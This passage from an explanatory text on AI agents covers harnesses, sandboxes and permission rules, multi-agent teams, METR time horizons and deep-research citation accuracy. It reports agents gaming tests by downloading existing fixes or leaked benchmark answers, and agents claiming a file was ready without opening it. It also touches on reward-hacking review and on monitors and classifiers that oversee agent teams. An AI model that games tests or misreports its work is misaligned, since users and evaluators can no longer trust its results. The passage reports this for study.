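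The researchers also tried saving the deleted results and giving the model a tool to retrieve them. The model never used the tool in more than half of the settings that offered it, and success did not improve. Li and colleagues use a more structured summary, with separate records of past events, the current subgoal, and experience with each tool. They argue that fixed fields reduce the loss of important details. The model can also choose when to summarise, for instance after finishing a subtask or abandoning a bad approach.

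A written plan is another kind of memory. In Fan and colleagues' harness, the model can update its plan with a tool, and the current version appears at the end of every input. The plan raised the smallest model's success rate on the software issues from 13.6% to 25.2%. For the largest model, it cut the cost by about 30% and lowered the success rate by two percentage points, mainly because the model did less checking after its edits.

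### Sandboxes, permission rules and limits

A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, that restricts which files, programs and networks an agent's commands can reach. A permission rule applies to individual tool calls. In Fan and colleagues' harness, a rule can allow a call, deny it or refer it to a person. Another check rejects any file path outside the project folder, including one that leads there through a link.

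Permission rules and sandboxes protect against different failures. A permission rule that checks only the command in step 4, `python july.py`, cannot distinguish a script that calculates averages from one that deletes the data. If the script does delete the data, a sandbox containing only a copy of readings.csv limits the damage. But a sandbox with access to the hydrologist's email account would not prevent an unwanted message, so sending email needs its own permission rule. Asking a person to approve every call is safer only if they read the requests.

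Network access can also invalidate a test result by letting the agent look up the answer. In Liu and Han's first tests on public software issues, described in *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), agents downloaded the existing fix from GitHub in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen runs with web access. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network in a way the agent could not change.

Limits on steps, tokens, time and money keep a stuck agent from running indefinitely. A limit that is too low cuts off useful work, while one that is too high makes the user pay for repetition. The outcome also depends on what the harness does when a limit is reached. When a single response from Qwen3.8-27B grew too long, the harness Claude Code cut it off and prompted the model to continue. OpenCode, an open-source harness, did not do this, and 34 of its runs on one set of 445 tasks ended with an overlong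 response. Of those 34 runs, 33 failed.

### How set-up faults appear in a trajectory

Repeated calls are the easiest fault to recognise. Suppose the hydrologist's agent runs `python july.py` six times without editing it and gets an error each time. The model may be too weak to fix the script, or the harness may have cut off the end of a long error message, where Python puts the cause. Fan and colleagues' harness reminds the model to change approach after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failures. These rules save money, but they don't restore the missing part of an error message.

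An instruction can disappear when the harness summarises old context. The hydrologist's request includes "do not change readings.csv", but the summary might contain only "Calculating July averages; the date column caused an error." If the agent's next call renames that column in readings.csv, the cause is that the summary left out the instruction. Fan and colleagues keep the original task and standing instructions word for word and compress only the middle of the history. That protects the original request but not a correction the user makes halfway through. Making readings.csv read-only is more reliable, because it works whether or not the instruction is still in the context.

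Agents also stop too early. An agent might report that july.csv is ready when it never opened the file, or when the file has rows for only eleven stations. On the software issues, 69% of the smallest model's runs ended before it had edited anything when it had no written plan, compared with 28% when it had one. A harness can require a check, such as counting the rows in the hydrologist's file, before it accepts a final reply.

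A normal ending is therefore weak evidence of success. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected records of 52,168 agent runs and scored proper endings separately from task success. Some runs ended cleanly without solving the task, while others earned credit despite an abnormal ending. Low token use sometimes meant that an agent had stopped early, and high use could include repeated failed actions.

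### How much the harness changes the result

Many published comparisons report that the harness has a large effect. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, another set of software tasks, with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code. Other comparisons with a fixed model found differences of more than 20 points between harnesses. But most of these studies ran each combination only once, and Liu and Han cite an experiment in which ten runs of the same set-up differed by up to six points. Some harnesses were also poorly connected to the test; one scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

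Liu and Han tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with only a shell. They also repeated runs with nothing changed, as a baseline for comparison. On the 45 hardest tasks from SWE-bench Verified, swapping the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same harness. Swapping the model changed 26%. No harness was best for all the models. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of the 45 tasks in every run.

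Some pairings still differed. OpenCode scored eight to nine points below the other two with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger task set, largely because of the cut-off responses. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, it scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent, but a test with only 45 tasks would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time. On the 445 easier tasks, most differences were reliably within five points.

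The harness had a more noticeable effect on cost. With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in success. Claude Code's opening instructions and tool descriptions took 16,600 tokens per step, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens in total despite its short opening, and it took 141 steps where Claude Code took 104.

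Stronger models also seem to need less help from the harness. *Beyond the Model* (2026) finds that SWE-agent, a fuller harness, beat mini-SWE-agent by 9.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 4.1 with Claude 4 Sonnet. The advantage did not shrink steadily in every model family, perhaps because very weak models cannot make good use of a complex harness.

How well a model performs also depends on how familiar it is with the harness. In an Nvidia experiment that Lambert describes, one model scored 34.6% in Qwen Code, a harness it already used fluently, and 3.8% in OpenAI's Codex. Reinforcement learning inside Codex raised its score there to 26.4%. Some developers now train a model in several harnesses for this reason.

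These results are compatible. A harness can ruin a run by overflowing the context window, dropping a response that was cut off or offering tools the model cannot use. Switching between mature harnesses that avoid these faults usually changes the cost more than the success rate.

### One agent or several

Several agents can work at the same time, each with its own context window, and one can check another's results. But every message between them is shorter than the work it describes, so information gets lost. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) applies the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, to this problem. If one agent knows the evidence only through another's message, nothing it does with the message can add information about the evidence. A single agent with the whole history doesn't depend on such messages. In the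 paper's experiments, one agent matched or beat several on questions that require linking facts, given equal budgets of reasoning tokens.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. A team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent, in relative terms, on financial analysis that divided into separate parts. Every team structure did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on planning in a game, where each step depended on earlier ones. Agents that worked separately and then pooled their results multiplied errors about 17-fold by the researchers' measure, compared with about four-fold when a coordinator checked the work.

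Extra agents tended to reduce performance once one agent alone could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explained only 37% of the variation in performance. The comparison may also have favored teams. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that the single agent averaged 7.2 turns, while the centrally coordinated team averaged 27.7. *PACE* (2026) cites another study, in which reaching a consensus among agents used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction and was no more accurate.

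A team therefore makes most sense when the work divides into parts and a person or program can check each one. The largest published example is a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalising it meant writing every step in a language such as Lean, so that a computer could check it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents did this in 11 days in 2026, with occasional directions from one researcher, Tianyi Peng. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses.

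The early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that the agents duplicated one another's work. DAPLab, a Columbia University group, built the Prove2Me platform, which solved this problem. It keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller ones its proof depends on. Agents could look up which statements were ready to prove and search plain-language descriptions for results to reuse. Statements and proofs were in separate files, so agents could work in parallel without editing the same text. An outside mathematician, who runs the blog Xena and had been formalising a different proof of the theorem, confirmed in *FLT* (2026) that Anthropic's proof was complete.

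In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a second run without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. One lead agent assigned tasks to 999 helpers. Each agent had a shell, a file editor, Lean and its own branch of the project in Git, a system for tracking and merging changes to files. A shared database held tasks and notes and could handle updates from all 1,000 agents at once. Earlier, when Anthropic put 100 agents on one machine, more than half of the runs exhausted its memory, disk or processors. This time each agent had its own virtual machine with no internet access, and all its requests to the model, Git and the database passed through a gateway. A classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions.

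The team finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as in September and produced a proof one-seventh as long. Besides having more agents, it used a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements, the necessary definitions and 47 results already proved in September. The harness also sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to continue. The agents still had to divide up most of the work themselves. A program checked each proof they submitted to the shared project, and few other tasks of this size have such a reliable check on every part.

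## Judging in advance whether an agent can do a task

A benchmark score gives a user only a rough idea of how likely an agent is to finish their task, because that task is not in the benchmark. The best-known attempt at a more general measure is the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a research nonprofit, devised the measure and publishes estimates for new models.

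### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another, working out the rules only from examples, takes 56 minutes. One of the longest, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by writing code for graphics processors, takes eight hours.

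The measurement has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would.
2. The model attempts the same tasks in a harness, now six times each. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for reward hacking.
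3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve often used for probabilities, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

If p is the chance of success and t is the human time, the curve has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

where a and b are numbers fitted for each model. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, so each doubling of a task's length divides the odds by the same factor.

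Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours. Its odds of success are 1 to 1 at 8 hours and 4 to 1 at 2 hours. Those lengths are two doublings apart, so each doubling of task length halves the odds. At 1 hour the odds are 8 to 1, a success rate of about 89%. At 32 hours they are 1 to 4, or 20%. At 8 minutes, the curve predicts that about one task in 60 will fail. For 99% success, the task would have to take a person less than five minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

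An eight-hour horizon describes how hard a task an agent can do, measured by how long a person would need. It does not mean that the agent can work alone for eight hours, as people often assume, and an agent that succeeds typically finishes several times faster than a person. Repeating a task does not make it longer in this sense. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could each take one. For an agent sorting 10,000 letters, the relevant measure is therefore how long a person needs to sort one. Debugging a complex system cannot be divided up this way, because each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

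### From one hour to 27 hours

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at around 50 minutes and found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set of tasks to 228 and revised the estimates. The first four rows below come from that revision, and the last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

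| Model | 50% horizon, in hours | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.8 |
| o3 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 | 5.3 to 66 |

The intervals widen because few tasks are long enough to test the newest models. Version 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

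The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. Revising the tasks raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131.

Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. When a model solves most of the hardest tasks, it is hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable with those tasks.

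METR then built harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

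This growth was hard to predict, even for someone who knew the measure well. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra had joined METR and considered that forecast much too low. The November figure is close to the original forecast, though the new tasks make an exact comparison impossible.

METR also tested models on work that depends on judgement, with less encouraging results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar"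 at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier, but a design at that level can apparently still be of no use to the people who asked for it.

Training may explain part of the difference. It may take months to find out whether a research direction was good, so there is no quick, verifiable reward for choosing well. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that tasks whose results are harder to check may not have sped up as much. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

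### How far to trust the number

METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty mainly from which models had solved it, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. This curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A tenfold rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore required much less improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their method also predicted success better than METR's on groups of tasks left out of the fitting.

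The flat stretch matters mostly for older models, because current horizons are far above it. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and their estimates of the models' ability, plotted without converting them to hours, show almost the same trend as METR's. They are concerned that difficulty may not keep rising steadily for tasks beyond the current limit of about 30 hours. Another flat stretch there could make a small improvement look like a large one.

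The human times are a further source of error. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate. In late November 2026, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons to allow for this uncertainty (*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*). The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. If the human times were all too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so an 8-hour horizon could be anything from 3.5 to 18 hours. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, because an average of successful times leaves out the people who found the task hardest.

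The trend could also be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are compared with the short ones. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. For now, the rate of growth is better established than any particular model's horizon.

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people who have about five years' relevant experience on average but are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real repairs to METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. So a repair that takes a maintainer half an hour may be a task of 2.5 to 9 hours on METR's scale. A maintainer who compares that half-hour with an agent's 8-hour horizon will overestimate the agent's chance of success.

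METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, because each comes with complete instructions and a clear test of success. Kwa and colleagues rated many of them for 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length, although they improved at similar rates on both. METR later found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score, and some code that passes its tests would still fail a maintainer's review.

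Outside software, the time a task takes a human may be a poor predictor of whether a model will succeed. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. When it applied its method to questions about videos, human time had little relation to model success. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study that found the same weak relation across a broad range of economically useful tasks.

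Recent company data suggest that the gap between test tasks and daily work is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs on their own staff's work. Extrapolating from METR's results, Naam estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 and 9 minutes.

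These ratios overstate the gap. METR's November figure of 27 hours was a 50% horizon, and in the original study 80% horizons were only about a fifth as long. If that still holds, the comparable 80% horizon is between five and six hours. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. But five hours is still more than 20 times as long as 12 minutes, and OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original ones. The internal figures are probably a better guide for someone whose requests are short, vague and full of references to earlier work.

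### Mistakes, repairs and repeated tries

Because the chances of success at each step multiply, long tasks can look almost hopeless. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of getting 100 steps right in a row, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting 1,000 right.

This calculation assumes that one wrong step ruins the whole task, but agents repair many of their mistakes, as the hydrologist's agent did after using the wrong column name. If an agent repairs nine out of ten mistakes before they do damage, only 0.1% of its steps cause lasting harm, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises to 0.999^100, or about 0.90. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and this ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

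Repair makes longer tasks possible, but the same agent would again have a 37% chance of completing a task with 1,000 steps. Repair also works only on mistakes that the agent can detect and undo. A missing column is easy to detect because it produces an error message. Temperatures mistakenly left in Fahrenheit are harder to detect because they still produce a plausible average. Even if the agent notices that it sent an email to the wrong person, it cannot take the email back.

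The shape of the success curve gives some evidence on how mistakes build up. If fatal mistakes came at a constant rate for each hour of human work, success would fall exponentially with task length, and the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a ratio of about one-fifth, so success falls more gradually than that, with more failures on short tasks and more successes on long ones. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares both kinds of curve on mathematical programming problems. The two curves rank models in nearly the same order and give horizons of similar size, so the choice matters little for comparing models, but more for predicting success on tasks much longer or shorter than the horizon.

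The fall is gradual partly because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for a model. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks near its horizon, which take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips caused most failures, nearly all these tasks would have had mixed results. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. A model's repeated runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, whereas independent runs would have done so in about 60%.

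Trying again therefore helps less than a 50% success rate suggests. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. If the agent always succeeds on a third of the tasks, never succeeds on another third and has an independent 50% chance on each attempt at the rest, its average success rate is still 50%, but three attempts produce at least one success only 62.5% of the time. When an agent has failed twice in the same way, changing the instructions, the tools or the model will usually help more than running it a third time.

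Even very easy tasks can produce mixed results. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people can answer. For one question, the model has to say how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so the researchers could measure whether a model was consistently right across repeated tries and small changes to the question.

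The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, they averaged 85.8%. The models were evidently able to answer, because they succeeded at least once in every family of questions. The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent of the 18 models to 80.1 for the least consistent. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

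These scores do not measure the failure rate on everyday easy work, because the exam concentrates on known weaknesses. Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. The exam also gives the models no tools. An agent could check a sum with Python, although code would help less with counting steaming mugs. The results still matter for a long task that contains an easy visual step, such as reading a value from a chart, because a horizon measured mostly on text may not reveal a weakness in such steps.

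Consistency matters most for repeated work. An agent that prepares a weekly report correctly 97% of the time will get one or two reports wrong in a year. A user can't tell from one successful trial which kind of mistake to expect, so it is worth running the agent several times on slightly different inputs before relying on it.

### Questions to ask about a task

A horizon is an average over many tasks, but a user has to judge whether an agent can do a particular one. The hydrologist might compare two possible jobs before deciding what to delegate.

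| Question | Compute July averages for twelve stations | Choose two stations to close |
|---|---|---|
| How long would it take a skilled newcomer? | Under an hour | Several days |
| Can anyone check the result? | Yes, by recomputing two stations | Only in part, since experts could disagree |
| How soon would a mistake show? | Within seconds, for a crash or a missing row | Perhaps years later |
| How much necessary context is unwritten? | Little, if the maintenance log is complete | A lot, such as which farms rely on which station |

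The first job suits an agent on all four counts, and the second on none. Most tasks are mixed. Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem took far longer than any published horizon, but Lean could check every part of the proof and return errors immediately. A short letter to a landowner about access to a station might take the hydrologist only ten minutes, but it would be a poor task to delegate if its tone depends on an old dispute that nobody wrote down. Length is a reasonable guide when tasks are otherwise similar, but a long task with a good check may be safer to delegate than a short task without one.

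The user can change some of these answers. The hydrologist could write down which farms use each station and ask the agent only for a table of costs, gaps in the data and distances to the nearest alternative. A person could check each column in a few minutes, and the hydrologist would still make the decision. The user can also test the agent on a similar job that somebody has already finished, withholding the answer and then comparing the results. The hydrologist could use last year's July averages for this, as long as the agent's folder does not contain last year's report.

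## Having an agent search and report

Google released an agent called Deep Research in December 2024, and OpenAI released one with the same name in February 2025 (*Agents Go Deep*). Each takes a question, searches the web for several minutes or longer and writes a report with citations. "Deep research" has become the general term for this kind of work. Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Deep Research*, argue that its defining feature is the number of separate concepts the search has to explore, not the length of the report. Even a one-line answer can require fifty searches.

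### From question to report

A search agent can change its query after reading the results, unlike a system that does a single lookup, such as retrieval-augmented generation. It needs few tools to do this. *DeepResearcher* (2025) gives its model one tool that accepts several web queries at once and another that opens a page and returns the parts the model has not yet read.

Suppose the hydrologist half remembers a paper and asks an agent to find it. The paper came out between 2012 and 2018 and covered a dammed river. Its researchers discarded a summer of readings from one station because low water had left the sensor in the air. Its first author later joined a national weather service. The agent breaks this description into conditions it can check separately. It starts with the discarded readings, because many papers meet the other conditions.

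| Round | Action | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for river sensors exposed to air below a dam | Mostly installation manuals, one of which uses the word "dewatered" | Search again with that word |
| 2 | Search for dewatered temperature sensors and dams | Papers from 2014 and 2017, with no mention of lost data in the abstracts | Read both in full |
| 3 | Read the two papers | The 2014 paper dropped one station's summer data for this reason; the 2017 paper lost data in a flood | Look up the 2014 paper's first author |
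| 4 | Search for the author's name and "weather service" | A staff page with the same name but no biography | Find a page that connects the two |
| 5 | Search for the name and the paper's title | A CV that lists both the paper and the job | Search once for rival papers, then stop |

A single lookup would have given the model only the manuals from round 1. The agent could still have confused two people with the same name in round 4. It compares sources until each condition has support and further searching seems unlikely to change the answer. Then it writes the report, citing the paper's methods section for the discarded data and the CV for the job.

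### BrowseComp

OpenAI's BrowseComp, released in April 2025, tests this kind of search with 1,266 questions. People wrote the questions to be hard to solve but have short answers that are easy to check. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the question writers also confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of Deep Research could not solve them. Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp* lists 2025 scores of 51.5% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 68.9% for its later ChatGPT agent.

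In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed scores of 91.5% for the new model, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark has 1,266 questions, so chance alone could move a score by about 1.6 points either way, and the order of these three is uncertain. The leaderboard site Steel.dev lists 84.0% for AREX-2, a model with only 27 billion parameters that anyone can download.

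Each score depends on the whole set-up, not just the model. Opus 5 could use up to 10 million tokens per question, and its harness condensed the history whenever it reached 200,000 tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B scored 69.0% when the harness condensed old context and 78.6% when the harness discarded it. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, tested four models with several search providers and limits of 1, 5 and 25 search turns. Its best result, 89.0%, came from Opus 5 with 25 turns.

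High scores may also include answers that agents found already published. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) warns that papers, leaderboards and logs increasingly expose BrowseComp's questions and answers. An agent on the open web can find one of these files by searching for a question's exact wording. Its trajectory would then show that it opened the file and answered without checking each of the question's conditions, but a grader who saw only the final answer would mark it correct.

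Researchers can control what an agent finds by giving it a fixed collection of documents. *BrowseComp-Plus* combines questions from BrowseComp with supporting documents that people have verified and misleading documents on similar subjects. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with one search engine. With a better one, it scored 70.1% and made fewer searches. Search-R1, the small model trained to search Wikipedia, scored only 3.86% with a keyword search engine. A fixed collection makes such comparisons fair, but it leaves out some of the open web's difficulties, such as pages that change or disappear.

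### Searching the scientific literature

Agents do much worse when the evidence lies deep inside scientific papers. *AutoResearchBench* (Xiong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 questions about computer science, which agents answer using a search tool that covers the full text of more than three million papers. In 600 questions, the agent has to find the one paper that fits a set of obscure clues, or conclude that none does. In the other 400, it has to list every paper that fits a description, about nine on average.

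Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the first kind of question, 9.39%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score on the second, 9.31%, on a measure called intersection over union:

score = correct papers listed / all papers that are correct, listed or both

If nine papers are correct and an agent lists twelve, including three of the nine, the score is 3 / (9 + 12 − 3), or about 17%.

Scores on the first kind of question are low partly because the researchers removed any question that a test agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash had solved, or that a person had answered within ten minutes. The 9.39% therefore doesn't measure how often agents succeed at ordinary literature searches. OpenAI's Deep Research, using its own harness, correctly answered 11 of 50 randomly chosen questions, or 22%. Because the sample is small, its true rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 35%.

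Other tests show large gaps in coverage. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven deep-research agents found 21% of the papers that experts had cited on a topic. Newer agents reached at most 25%, mainly by listing more papers, which brought in more irrelevant ones. *DRBench Pro* (2026) lists results from a broader test of research reports, in which six products recovered 33% to 40% of the expected information. Experts could reasonably have cited other papers, but a user who needs every relevant paper cannot rely on one of these searches.

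Deciding when to stop searching is part of the difficulty. On the list questions, GPT-5.4 averaged fewer than four turns and missed most of the correct papers. Opus 4.6 averaged 27 turns but scored lower, because it did not filter out papers that broke one of the conditions. Sonnet 4.6 found 34% of the correct papers, but only 6% of the papers it listed were correct. To check the answer key, experts examined a sample of the extra papers from three models and found that 96% did break a condition.

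Longer reasoning lowered the list scores of all three models tested and improved only DeepSeek-V3.2's score on the single-paper questions. Repeated runs helped more. The AutoResearchBench Team reports on its project page that Kimi K2.5 found the right paper 6% of the time in a single run, but found it at least once in 16 runs for 24% of the questions. A user can benefit from repeated runs by checking each proposed paper against the clues. Repeated runs helped less with lists because they tended to miss the same papers.

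### Whether cited pages support the claims

A citation's link may be dead, or it may lead to an irrelevant page or to a relevant page that does not support the sentence. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked for all three faults in reports by 14 models on 130 questions. A program matched sentences to citations and fetched the pages. A language model, which the researchers had calibrated against their own review of 50 to 100 judgments, then judged relevance and support. The table gives some of the results.

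| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Finding that a linked page is on the right subject tells a reader little about whether the claim is correct. Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, so newer models were not always better.

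The share of supported claims also fell as the agents searched more. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, it fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues think that models mix up facts when they combine many sources. Another possible reason is that a report based on two tool calls makes fewer and simpler claims. Either way, reports from longer searches need more checking.

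The exact percentages depend on the scoring rules. When a passage has one citation at the end, Onweller and colleagues apply it to every uncited sentence before it, so a background sentence counts as an error if the cited page does not cover it. An unsupported claim may still be true. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a looser standard. It passes a citation that supports some of a sentence's key points, but separately penalises factual sentences with no citation. If a sentence gives a dam's height and date and the cited page confirms only the height, the citation could pass this test and fail a stricter one.

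No single citation error rate applies to all agent-written reports. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier test in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, which still leaves about one citation in 17 wrong. It also cites DRACO, a set of 100 tasks based on real requests to the search company Perplexity, on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

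Some errors arise when one agent writes up what others have found. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines a system in which a planner divides the question, several researchers write notes, and a writer combines them. Each researcher numbers its own sources, so source 3 in one note may be a different page from source 3 in another. If the writer confuses them, it can cite the wrong page for a correct fact. The writer also receives a list of verified links and may base a sentence on a page's title alone.

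### Errors that citations do not reveal

A report can be wrong even when every citation supports its sentence. Suppose an agent writes that a dam opened in 1962 and cites a newspaper, an encyclopedia and a tourist site. If all three copied the date from one press release, the agent has really found only one source. Identical wording or a shared odd mistake suggests copying. The agent should trace the date back to the earliest page it can find, preferably one written when the dam opened.

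Agents may also report that something does not exist when they have only failed to find it. In AutoResearchBench, one in ten of the single-paper questions has no answer, so an empty list is sometimes correct. But when Xiong and colleagues examined a sample of failures, they found six runs that wrongly ended with an empty list after retrieving an average of 119 papers. The agents had not kept track of which conditions each paper met. A user would see the same empty list whether or not a matching paper existed. "No study exists" is a much stronger claim than "six searches of two databases found no study", and only the second helps the hydrologist decide where else to look.

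Old pages cause a third kind of error. A 2019 page about a reservoir's operating rules may still rank first in search results after the rules change in 2025. If the agent relies on that page, its sentence will match the source but be out of date. A recent date does not rule this out, because a website may update the date without revising the text.

### Setting up a search

The user can prevent some of these problems by deciding what kind of search the question needs. An agent needs breadth to compare flood warnings in ten countries, with a few good sources for each. It needs depth to find the hydrologist's half-remembered paper, because each result determines the next query. A request for "everything about" a subject gives the agent no basis for choosing between the two or deciding when to stop.

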